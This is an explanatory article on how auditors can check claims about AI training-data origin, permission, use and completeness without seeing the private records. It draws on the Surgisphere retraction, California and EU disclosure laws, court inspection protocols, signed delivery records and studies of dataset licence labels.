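# How auditors can verify training data provenance without seeing the private data

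## What does an auditor have to verify, and why not simply look at the data?

The provenance of training data is the documented history of where the data came from, who handled it, and on what terms. Organisations that train artificial intelligence (AI) models make claims about provenance to customers, regulators and courts, such as that a model was trained only on licensed articles, or only on the records of patients who had agreed. Anyone can read public data, but medical records and purchased archives are mostly private, and the people who keep them often have a legal duty not to disclose them. An auditor must therefore check these claims on behalf of people who will never see the records, and may see only some of the records or none.

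### The Surgisphere affair

Medical research ran into this problem in 2020. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were then trying against COVID-19. The data came from Surgisphere, an American analytics company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. According to The Scientist's *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere*, the paper covered 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals on six continents, and only Surgisphere could access the database. The study linked the drugs to more deaths and heart rhythm problems. Within days, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own trial, as CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reported.

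Researchers who could not open the database compared its totals with public figures. Surgisphere had also supplied the data for a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* three weeks earlier, and James Watson and other signatories (2020) checked that paper's numbers country by country in *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results*. The paper reported 346 confirmed patients admitted to three Turkish hospitals by 15 March, but the Turkish health ministry had reported 191 positive cases nationwide by 18 March. For the United Kingdom, the paper reported 706 patients in seven hospitals, when a high proportion of the country's patients were in London and no London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases. The signatories asked Surgisphere for details of the data's provenance, the journal for an independent validation, and both for an assurance that the data had been collected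 legally and ethically.

Three of the *Lancet* authors arranged an independent review, with Desai's consent, to trace the origin of the database, confirm that it had no gaps and repeat the analysis. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) explains that Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would violate client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew without completing the review. The three authors, who could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", retracted the paper 13 days after it appeared. *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) withdrew the *New England Journal* paper on the same day.

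A real registry of hospital records would have client contracts and duties of confidentiality, so an honest company could have refused for the same reason, and the refusal told the reviewers little. The comparison with public counts was more useful, but it can only expose an impossible total, not confirm that a plausible one is genuine. Journalists at *The Guardian* used another check that required no patient data, and found that hospitals which had supposedly contributed records had never heard of the company, according to an account a year later in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

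The academics who co-wrote the two papers apparently published without access to the raw data, and when doubts arose, outsiders had no agreed way to check it. *The Lancet* then began requiring that more than one author access and verify the data, and that one of them come from the academic side of any partnership with a company. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, doubted that these reforms were realistic. He told The Hospitalist that "ultimately, it boils down to trust", and that nobody outside the companies audits private databases of this kind.

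### Four roles and four claims

Surgisphere's papers reported statistics rather than a trained model, but training a model involves the same roles. The *developer* trains the model and makes the claim under audit. The *data holder* supplies or keeps the data, and may be a hospital, a publisher or the developer itself. The *auditor* tests the claim. A *third party* is anyone who was not present at the audit and must rely on its result, such as a court, a patient, a customer or a foreign regulator. In 2020 Surgisphere was the data holder, the papers' authors were roughly in the developer's role, and the reviewers were the auditors. The WHO was a third party that interrupted a trial because of a result it could not check.

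An invented case makes the auditor's task concrete. A developer sells a model that helps doctors with diagnosis. The developer says that it trained the model on 1,048,576 patient records (2 to the power of 20) from four hospitals, all with permission, and on none of the records of 12,000 patients who withdrew. That statement contains four claims:

- The *origin claim*: each record came from the hospital named as its source.
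- The *permission claim*: the developer could lawfully use each record for this training.
- The *use claim*: the developer did in fact train this model on the stated records.
- The *completeness claim*: the developer trained it on nothing else, and so on none of the 12,000.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be the only true one or the only false one.

| Claim | How it could be the only false claim | How it could be the only true claim |
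|---|---|---|
| Origin | One hospital's files really came from a data broker, under a licence that allows training. | The files are genuine, but the patients refused permission, and the developer left the files unused and trained on other data. |
| Permission | The patients had agreed to a different kind of research. | All the files came from a broker under a valid licence. The developer used half of them and added other data. |
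| Use | The developer trained on half of the records and on nothing else. | The developer trained on every declared file, but had stolen the files from a fifth hospital, and it added the withdrawn patients' records. |
| Completeness | The developer used every declared record and added the withdrawn patients' records. | The developer stole the files from a fifth hospital, and trained on half of them and nothing else. |

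People can dispute whether data may be used for training even when its origin and its use in training are not in question. This happened with Foresight, a model that researchers at two London universities were developing to predict future health outcomes, using de-identified National Health Service (NHS) data from 57 million people in England. The work took place entirely in a secure NHS computing environment, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that NHS England paused development after a joint committee of two doctors' bodies objected. The committee had not known that data from general practitioners (GPs), collected for COVID-19 research, was being used to train an AI model. It also asked NHS England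 to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator. Pulse, a news outlet for GPs, reported that NHS England's data protection officer would review the matter. An auditor could have read every record without finding the problem, because the terms on which doctors had shared the data were recorded elsewhere.

Two American cases are similar. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine disclosed the improper use of patient information in radiology AI research. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reports on a class action that alleges Dayton Children's Hospital let a software vendor take recordings of patients' conversations offsite and use them to improve the vendor's products.

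The origin claim is hard to verify partly because developers rarely train on records as a hospital keeps them; they select, clean and convert them first. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) therefore count these transformations as part of provenance, and say current systems cannot fully verify this stage. Even if a hospital confirms that it sent a file, the auditor must still connect that file to the numbers that entered the training run.

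### Why completeness is the hardest

Auditors usually rely on random sampling, but it cannot test the completeness claim, which concerns records that are not on the developer's list. Suppose that 1% of the declared records in the hospital case were forgeries, and that the auditor could recognise a forgery by asking the hospital about it. A random sample of 300 records would contain at least one forgery with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Now suppose that every declared record is genuine, but the developer secretly added one record for each of the 12,000 patients who withdrew, enlarging the training set by about 1.1%. The auditor would not find any of these additions in a sample of 300 declared records, or even by checking all 1,048,576.

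Tests on the training process face a similar difficulty. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that a developer give the auditor its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. One of their tests relies on memorisation: a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after it has trained on it. An auditor can use this test to notice that the developer skipped some of the declared data, but not to find undeclared data, because the auditor does not know which passages to try. Repeating a stretch of the training revealed additions in their experiments with GPT-2, a small language model. But an auditor can practically repeat only a few stretches, and Choi and colleagues concede that a developer who adds a modest amount of data in a few places would escape detection.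 For this reason, they say, their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The withdrawn patients' records would be a similar addition.

The completeness claim "none of these 12,000 patients' records went in" is easier to test than "nothing else went in" because the auditor has a list of records to search for. But somebody must keep the withdrawn patients' records, or some fingerprint of them, to make that check possible, and a patient who withdraws may well want the hospital to keep nothing. The developer also has to say where the training began, because many developers start from a model that somebody else has already trained on other data. If the diagnostic model began that way, the statement that it learned only from four hospitals is false unless the developer limits the claim to its own part of the training.

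### What stands in the way of plain inspection

If an auditor asked for a copy of all the data in the hospital case, the first objection would concern patients' consent. A patient who agreed to let a developer train a model on her record did not thereby agree to let an auditor read it. The audit is another use of the data and needs its own justification. Doctors and hospitals answer for such uses. In the Foresight dispute, the chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) called GPs "data controllers", the legal term for those who decide how and why others may process personal data, and said they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". Removing names does not always protect patients, because an unusual combination of diagnoses, dates and places can still identify a person.

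Contracts are a separate barrier, because a hospital that supplies data will usually restrict who else may see it. The supply agreement may also be confidential, although it is often the best evidence of permission to use the data. Surgisphere withheld its client contracts along with the patient data, so the reviewers could not establish which hospitals had signed one.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A carefully assembled dataset is expensive, and a competitor who learned its contents could avoid much of that expense. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues observe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) that companies increasingly treat both data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as trade secrets. They argue that the usual remedy, an outside auditor whom both sides trust, is rarely practical. The auditor would need to understand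 model training in depth and have security good enough to protect the secrets, and in many cases no candidate satisfies both the developer and the people who want the audit.

The worry about trade secrets, and much of the worry about patients, arises because data is easy to copy. An auditor who returns a disk of a million patient records may have kept a copy, and neither the hospital nor the developer can confirm otherwise. Even a scrupulous auditor adds one more place from which the records could be stolen. Choi and colleagues assume an auditor who can keep the material safe, and they leave confidentiality to later work. Laws that require developers to disclose information about their training data face the same problem when they ask for more than a summary.

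The data can also be too large for a person to read. At one minute per record, one person reading for eight hours a day would need about 2,185 working days, or roughly ten years, to read the 1,048,576 records in the hospital case. Foresight drew on more than 10 billion items of healthcare data, according to Becaris Publishing, and reading those at one second each would take over 300 years without a break. Software can search such a collection for duplicates or impossible dates, but the auditor still has to decide what to search for.

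Even an auditor with full access to the data would need other methods. An auditor who reads the files can judge whether the records look like hospital records, but not whether the hospital ever held them, whether the patients agreed, or whether the developer trained this model on them. To check the last of these directly, the auditor would have to repeat the whole training run, and Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited.

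### Three questions to ask of any method

The available methods range from contracts and locked rooms to cryptography and statistical tests on the finished model. For each method, we can ask which of the four claims it tests, whom one must trust, and whether its evidence convinces a third party or only the auditor.

The question about claims helps auditors notice when a developer offers strong evidence for one claim as though it covered them all, which is a common mistake. A signed letter from each of the four hospitals would be good evidence of where the records came from, but it wouldn't show what the developer did with them afterwards.

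The developer and the hospitals must trust the auditor not to leak what it sees, and everyone else must trust it to be competent and honest. Some methods shift this trust to other people, such as the maker of a computer chip or the clerk who recorded the patients' consent, but hardly any remove the need for it. Comparing Surgisphere's totals with public statistics came close, since it required trusting only the health ministries that had published the counts, but it could do no more than cast doubt on the totals.

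Whether other people can check an audit depends on what evidence the auditor can give them. An auditor who reads records in a locked room may be fully convinced, but a court in another country would still have only the auditor's word. *The Lancet*'s rule that two authors must verify the data has the same limit, because readers still have to trust those two people. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues aim to let anyone check the evidence without seeing a record. In their scheme, the developer publishes a mathematical proof about the training and a commitment, a value that fixes the hidden data so that nobody can swap it later without detection. The proof takes the committed data as given, so forged records would pass as easily as real ones. Balan and colleagues knew of no working system in 2025 that joined such proofs into an unbroken chain from the data's source to the model's output.

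## What can the law make developers show, and what have inspections found?

California and the European Union (EU) require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries contain little that an auditor could test. Some regulators can demand much more in private. In the United States, people who sue a developer can also ask to inspect the data itself. Inspectors in these lawsuits see far more than the summaries show, but they usually have to keep most of it secret.

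### What developers must publish

California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, which produce content such as text, images, audio or video, if they were released since 2022, whether or not users pay for them. The developer must post documentation of the training data on its own website. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics for a "high-level summary". An earlier version of the bill had a stricter requirement, a "description of each dataset", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The firm says the change acknowledged that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary, but adds that a single collective summary of all the datasets would arguably be contrary to the law's purpose.

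Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what goes into the form. The form covers every stage from initial training to fine-tuning.

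| Subject | California (AB 2013) | EU (Article 53(1)(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Sources or owners, at a high level | Names of large datasets, and a general description of the others |
| Private datasets | Whether the developer bought or licensed any datasets | Whether the provider has licences, and for which media; names of other private datasets only if publicly known |
| Web pages | No separate topic | Names of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection period, and a summary of the most relevant domains |
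| Quantity | Number of data points, which may be in general ranges | One of three ranges for each medium |
| Personal data | Whether the datasets contain personal information | Which of the provider's products supplied user data |
| Individual works or records | Not required | Not required |

The EU's ranges are very wide. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so one developer could use thousands of times as much text as another and tick the same box. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. It also asked for less detail about licensed data, reasoning that rightsholders, as parties to the licences, already know about them. That works for a publisher checking on its own archive, but not for an outside auditor, who is not a party to the licences.

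Neither law would likely help in the hospital case. AB 2013 covers systems intended for members of the public, and the definitions in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) exclude a hospital's medical staff from that group. Under the EU's rules, a model that only helps doctors diagnose patients would probably not count as general-purpose.

### What an auditor can do with a published summary

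Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data in Europe. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for every summary available by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from major providers, even though many of them had released updated models since the form appeared. The researchers also devised 242 measures of a summary's quality, which regulators can use to spot gaps and vague answers. These measures assess only the summary, so an auditor would still have to compare it with the data.

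OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model reached the EU market. OpenAI states that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours of audio. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It says it also used private datasets from third parties, which it describes as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

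An auditor testing the origin claim could download Common Crawl, but would not learn from the summary which part of the archive OpenAI used or which pages its filters removed. The auditor would have no supplier to contact about the private datasets. The form also asks for the most relevant domains that the provider's crawlers visited. OpenAI answered with categories, such as "legal and government resources", and named no website. In a footnote to its notice, the Commission describes this part of the form as a list of domain names covering the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains. But the notice also calls for a "summarised narrative form", and a provider could cite that phrase to defend an answer like OpenAI's.

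The permission claim has even less support. When asked whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to private archives. An auditor would need the agreements themselves, especially the clauses on whether the partner allowed training.

To test completeness, an auditor needs a definite list to compare with the training files. OpenAI's categories are not clearly defined, and it says that "some data" was collected no later than August 2025 but does not specify when it collected the rest. A few of its answers are more precise. For example, OpenAI says that it did not train GPT-5.2 on people's interactions with that model, but did use interactions with its other products. An auditor with access to the company's internal records could check that claim, and OpenAI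 could be fined if the claim were false.

The Californian summaries contain less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in fewer than 300 words. It mentions "trillions of tokens" of content and says some of the data "may include personal information". Anthropic's summary explains more and has a separate entry for each topic. But according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), neither company identified the specific datasets it used, and other developers will probably model their summaries on these two.

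In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a full account of a dataset's contents would not explain why those contents are there. Outsiders do not know how the big developers' crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first, and earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Orr says developers build datasets through improvised and repeated decisions and afterwards describe the work as a tidy sequence, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

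Orr is mainly concerned with bias and accountability. An auditor could often settle a permission claim without knowing a developer's reasons, so his point matters more for the origin claim, which depends on a record of how the developer selected and converted each file. If the developer writes that record months later from memory, the auditor has much less to check the claim against.

### The trade-secret objection

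xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to block AB 2013. The complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, attacks a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". On this view the secret lies largely in the choice of data, which a competitor could copy by buying the same archives.

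xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. As an example of the vagueness, PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports, the company asked whether it could simply give "the Internet" as a source or would have to name sites such as the Library of Congress. The vagueness argument sits awkwardly with the one about property, because if "the Internet" is an acceptable answer, xAI can comply without giving away a secret.

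Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would expose much. A company can say that it filters its data without describing the filter, and he thinks it would be highly unusual for a court to find a trade secret in the level of detail that OpenAI and Anthropic published. But he finds California's position weaker for systems released since 2022, because a developer cannot undo its decision to enter the Californian market. He also accepts that disclosure only to a regulator might serve part of the public interest.

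In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but did not find it likely, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He also criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could hardly describe its secrets in a public filing to prove that it had them.

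xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and in the meantime developers must continue to publish. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

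Even if California wins, AB 2013 does not give auditors the right to compare a summary with the data it describes. Japan's Principles Code of August 2026 is weaker still because it is not binding.

### What regulators can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says it can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order a provider to correct a problem. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not delay these powers. During negotiations over the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted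 that the postponement concerned high-risk AI systems and did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The documents that the AI Office can request should be more useful than the public summaries. Article 53 also requires most providers to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. Under Annex XI, that documentation must include the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. With access to a model, the office could also try membership inference, a statistical test that estimates from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data.

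It is less clear how far the AI Office will use these powers to check provenance. The European Commission says that the office may verify whether a provider has filled in the summary correctly, but will not go through it work by work or check whether the provider used specific content. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her books will therefore have to seek a remedy elsewhere, usually in court. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office was expected to begin with priorities such as safety and security. Staffing may also be a constraint. Lawfare cites a Pour Demain report that called the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

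Data protection authorities can access private records more directly. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can carry out a data protection audit of an organisation, order it to provide information, and obtain access to its premises, equipment and all the personal data the authority needs for its work. An organisation that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

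If the hospital case arose in the EU, an authority could use these powers to compare the training files with the hospitals' consent records and search for the 12,000 patients who withdrew. It could also read the supply contracts, which the Surgisphere reviewers never saw. Its officials have a duty of professional secrecy, so the patients might learn its conclusion but could not examine the evidence. The GDPR covers only personal data, so an authority would have no reason to investigate whether a developer had permission to use an archive of engineering drawings.

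Three American states passed laws on independent AI audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to commission an audit every year. California will set standards for auditors and bar unregistered ones from offering AI audits, and Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The Illinois audits support a law about catastrophic risks. The coalition describes the auditors' task in all three states as checking safety protocols and legal compliance, and does not mention training data. An auditor checking legal compliance in California might reasonably ask whether a developer has posted its AB 2013 summary, but that check would not involve examining the data to see whether the summary is true.

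### How a court inspection works

American courts offer private parties a stronger tool, called discovery. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a judge can penalise a side that refuses. Authors suing AI developers for copyright infringement have used discovery to get access to training data.

In September 2024, the two sides in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case that a group of authors brought in California, had a protocol for inspecting the training data. OpenAI provides the data in a secured room, on a computer without an internet connection. The authors' lawyers and experts sign a non-disclosure agreement before they go in. They can take notes under supervision but cannot copy the data.

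Authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York were still negotiating a similar protocol in March 2025. By then they had agreed on rules for inspecting source code, the instructions that programmers write. Those rules, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), do not decide how anyone may inspect training data, but they follow the same pattern as the Californian protocol and give a detailed picture of what an inspection involves:

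1. The inspecting side gives at least five business days' notice and names everyone who will attend. Only its outside lawyers and up to three approved outside experts may see the code.
2. The company loads the code, in searchable form, onto a computer with no network connection. The computer stays at the company's offices, at its lawyers' offices or at another place that both sides accept.
3. Inspectors who want particular search software supply it seven days ahead. The company installs it, and cannot unreasonably refuse.
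4. The inspectors leave their phones, laptops, cameras and storage devices outside. The company may watch them from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody copies or transmits the code.
5. They type notes on an offline computer and may not copy a line of code into them. At the end of each day they transfer the notes to a storage device under the company's supervision.
6. They can request a reasonable number of printouts for court papers, with no more than 50 consecutive pages of code. The company can challenge the amount.
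7. If they quote the code in a court filing, they file it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. They destroy their copies once the case no longer requires them.

The third step would matter most for training data. Inspectors would have to rely on searches, so the quality of an inspection would depend on the tools they bring and the time they have to run them. A search for distinctive sentences from a novel can find a copy of it among billions of documents, but it could miss the copy if the developer had already converted the text to tokens or split it into pieces that the software did not recognise. The developer also learns which tools the inspectors use, although it should not learn what they conclude.

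### What an inspection can establish

An expert who finds a novel in the training files has strong evidence that the developer held a copy. Showing that the developer trained a particular model on that copy takes more evidence, because companies collect data that they later filter out or never use. A lawsuit has an advantage here over a visit to a data room, because discovery also covers source code, internal messages and employees' sworn testimony. Lawyers can use these to trace a file from storage to the training run.

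Permission is also unusually easy to check in copyright cases. A novelist knows whether she licensed her book, so once her experts have found it in the training data, the main questions left are what the developer did with it and whether that was legal. In the hospital case, an inspector who found a patient's record would still need separate evidence that the patient had consented.

People outside the case benefit much less from this process. Under rules like those in New York, the inspectors' notes are confidential and any excerpt in a filing is sealed. If the two sides settle before trial, the public may never learn what the experts found, and once the experts have destroyed their copies, nobody can repeat their work from the same material. A judgment is public and carries a court's authority, but it covers only the questions the parties chose to dispute. Patients and foreign regulators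 cannot take part unless they bring their own case. Unlike the sponsors of some clinical trials, courts have no standing panel to consider outsiders' requests.

Inspectors see only the material that the developer has loaded onto the computer, so they rely on the developer to search its files thoroughly and disclose the results honestly. A dispute with Meta shows how hard it is to check whether a disclosure is complete. In September 2026 copyright plaintiffs told a federal judge in California that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as material used to train its AI. A single monthly magazine publishes 204 issues in that time. The judge told Meta's lawyer that Meta's count "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

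Like the doubts about Surgisphere's totals, the judge's doubt rested on an implausible number, and it did not show which other magazines Meta had used, if any. But unlike Surgisphere's reviewers, a judge can order a company to search again and make its employees answer questions under oath. If the company disobeys an order, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to treat the disputed facts as proved against it. A developer that leaves out a dataset therefore risks a serious penalty if someone finds it, but the other side first has to suspect that something is missing. Nine magazines were few enough to make the judge suspicious, but a developer that disclosed several thousand issues and left out a few hundred probably would not have raised the same doubt.

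## How can an auditor check that data sources and permissions are genuine?

A court inspection starts with the developer's files, but an auditor can also start with the hospitals and publishers that supplied the data, and check what they sent and what they agreed to. Most of this evidence is contracts, consent forms and delivery notes, so the auditor can test the claims about origin and permission while reading few or none of the data records.

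### What a provenance record should contain

A usable provenance record shows where the data came from, when and how it was collected, and the licence or other legal basis for using it. It also lists the purposes the source permitted, any withdrawals, and every later transformation, such as removing names or converting scans to text. Without the permitted purposes, an auditor cannot tell whether a patient who agreed to cancer research also agreed to have their data used to train a commercial product.

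Two existing standards cover most of this. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, wrote the first version of one, and the standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop it further. *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (OASIS, 2026) invites public comment on the committee's draft, dated 7 May 2026. The other is SPDX, a format for listing software components and their licences, which now has a profile for datasets. The table compares that profile with the OASIS standard's fields, as listed in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* by Lisa Bobbit, the committee's co-chair.

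| What the auditor needs | OASIS standard | SPDX dataset profile |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source and issuer | Originator |
| Date and means of collection | Creation date and method | Dates, and a description of the collection process |
| Licence or legal basis | Legal rights and licensing rules | Declared licence and concluded licence |
| Permitted purposes | Intended use and restrictions | Intended use, in free text |
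| Transformations | Lineage | Description of the preparation steps |
| Withdrawals | No field listed | No dedicated field |

SPDX's *Dataset* requires every dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which the dataset's authors state, and exactly one concluded licence, which the person completing the record believes applies. If the two differ, the auditor knows that somebody made a legal judgement and can ask for the reasons. The field for permitted purposes is free text, so a person has to read the entry and decide whether the developer kept to it. SPDX's *intendedUse* gives the example of medical data from one demographic group, which developers should use only to make predictions about that group.

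C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed provenance information to individual files, such as photographs. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) points out that the creator vouches for the file when making it. An auditor could use the signature to confirm that a picture came from a particular agency, but the signature could not cover a licence that the agency sold years later.

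To check withdrawals of consent, an auditor would need a separate type of record. *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, by Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, explains how to implement an international specification for machine-readable consent records, which organisations can exchange as receipts. According to BSI's *Privacy technologies. Consent record information structure*, the specification's aims include managing the life cycle of recorded consent, so a hospital could use it to track who has withdrawn consent. Hospitals may also hold provenance data about each entry in a patient's record. The NHS's *Provenance Data Standard* covers the professional who carried out the activity, the date and place, and the person who recorded it. An auditor could ask a hospital whether the named professional worked there on that date, without asking about the patient.

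### How a signature changes the evidence

If the developer fills in all these fields, the auditor has only the developer's word for them. The evidence is much better if the data holder digitally signs a delivery record. A hospital, for example, creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It computes a hash of the data file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses the secret key to sign the hash along with the other delivery details. Anyone with the public key can then check that the hospital signed those details and that the file hasn't changed.

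A developer without the hospital's private key can no longer falsely name the hospital as a source. The hospital cannot later deny the delivery, and a court in another country can check the signature without having been at the audit. These protections depend on the public key belonging to the hospital. A dishonest developer could invent a hospital and create a key for it, so the auditor should get each public key directly from the hospital or from a body that checks hospitals' identities.

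*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system in which both the seller and the customer sign. It is intended for companies that sell a continuous supply of data, such as sensor readings, to customers who keep retraining their models. Each delivery record contains the identities of the seller and the customer, the hash of the delivered file, the time, and a link to the previous delivery. The customer must also register a model trained on each delivery, or the deliveries stop. Oda put the cost of recording one full cycle, from preparing the data to passing on the trained model, at about 13 cents on a cheap blockchain network. An audited database could hold the same records without a blockchain.

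Oda's system does not check whether the customer's reports are true, so a customer could register the hash of any file and call it a model trained on the data. A hospital's signature does not prove that its statement is true either. If a hospital signs a statement that all its patients consented when some did not, the auditor knows who is responsible for the false statement, which is useful in a lawsuit but does not protect the patients.

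People have more reason to sign honestly if somebody checks a sample of what they sign. Baskaran and colleagues propose this for websites that license their pages to AI companies. The website and the AI company each report a hash of the delivered page, and a broker downloads 5% of the pages again to compare. A website that misreported 60 deliveries would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of escaping every check. The AI company could cheat more easily by copying the text into a separate training system and leaving that copy out of the log. Baskaran and colleagues accept that their design could detect this only through contractual audit rights and statistical signs of unusual activity.

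### Deliveries and withdrawals in the hospital case

The four hospitals and the developer could divide the signing as follows:

1. Each hospital signs a delivery record containing the hash of the file, the number of records, the legal basis and the permitted purposes. The hospital's data protection officer should approve it, because the department that negotiated the deal has an interest in seeing it go through.
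2. The developer checks that the file matches the hash, and signs to confirm receipt.
3. Whenever the developer cleans or converts the file, it signs a record that links the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one.
4. When a patient withdraws, the hospital signs a notice that refers to the original delivery and identifies the patient's record by a code.
5. The developer signs a reply, stating when it removed the record and whether it had already trained a model on it.

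Nobody should edit the original delivery record after a withdrawal, because the auditor needs to know what the developer was allowed to do on each date. The hospital could also build its signed hash as a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others.

Suppose a hospital delivers its data on 1 March and a patient withdraws consent on 10 April. If the developer starts training on 1 May, the training set should not include the patient's record. If it starts on 1 April instead, it has permission at the time, and under the GDPR a withdrawal of consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. But the developer in our example says that it trained on none of the 12,000 withdrawn patients' records, which would be false even though the training was lawful. The signed dates would let the auditor notice this false claim. They would not reveal a developer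 that falsely reported removing a record, since only the developer observes steps 3 and 5.

### How reliable are existing licence labels?

Few datasets come with signed delivery records. Developers find many public datasets on websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where the only evidence of permission is often a short label naming a licence. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked these labels for 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered all the licence information they could find, looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself, and sorted the licences by permitted use.

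GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this to about 30% by searching further. They also judged the sites' labels too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases respectively, often because contributors had mistaken the accompanying code's licence for the data's. Those percentages include restricted datasets with no label as well as those with a wrong one. On Hugging Face, of the 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use, 122 had a label permitting commercial use and 217 had no licence label.

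A correct label can still mislead if the dataset's makers took material from elsewhere. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that traces a dataset's sources, and their sources in turn. On each legal criterion, a dataset receives the worst score found among itself and all its sources. Of the 2,852 datasets whose own terms appeared to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still passed after the agent traced their sources. UltraFeedback, for example, has a permissive licence, but its makers relied on scraped web pages and on output from OpenAI's GPT-4. The 21% partly reflects cautious scoring, which treats scraped web pages as high-risk although a court might allow their use. The agent also missed just under 19% of the important sources, while human experts missed more than 35%.

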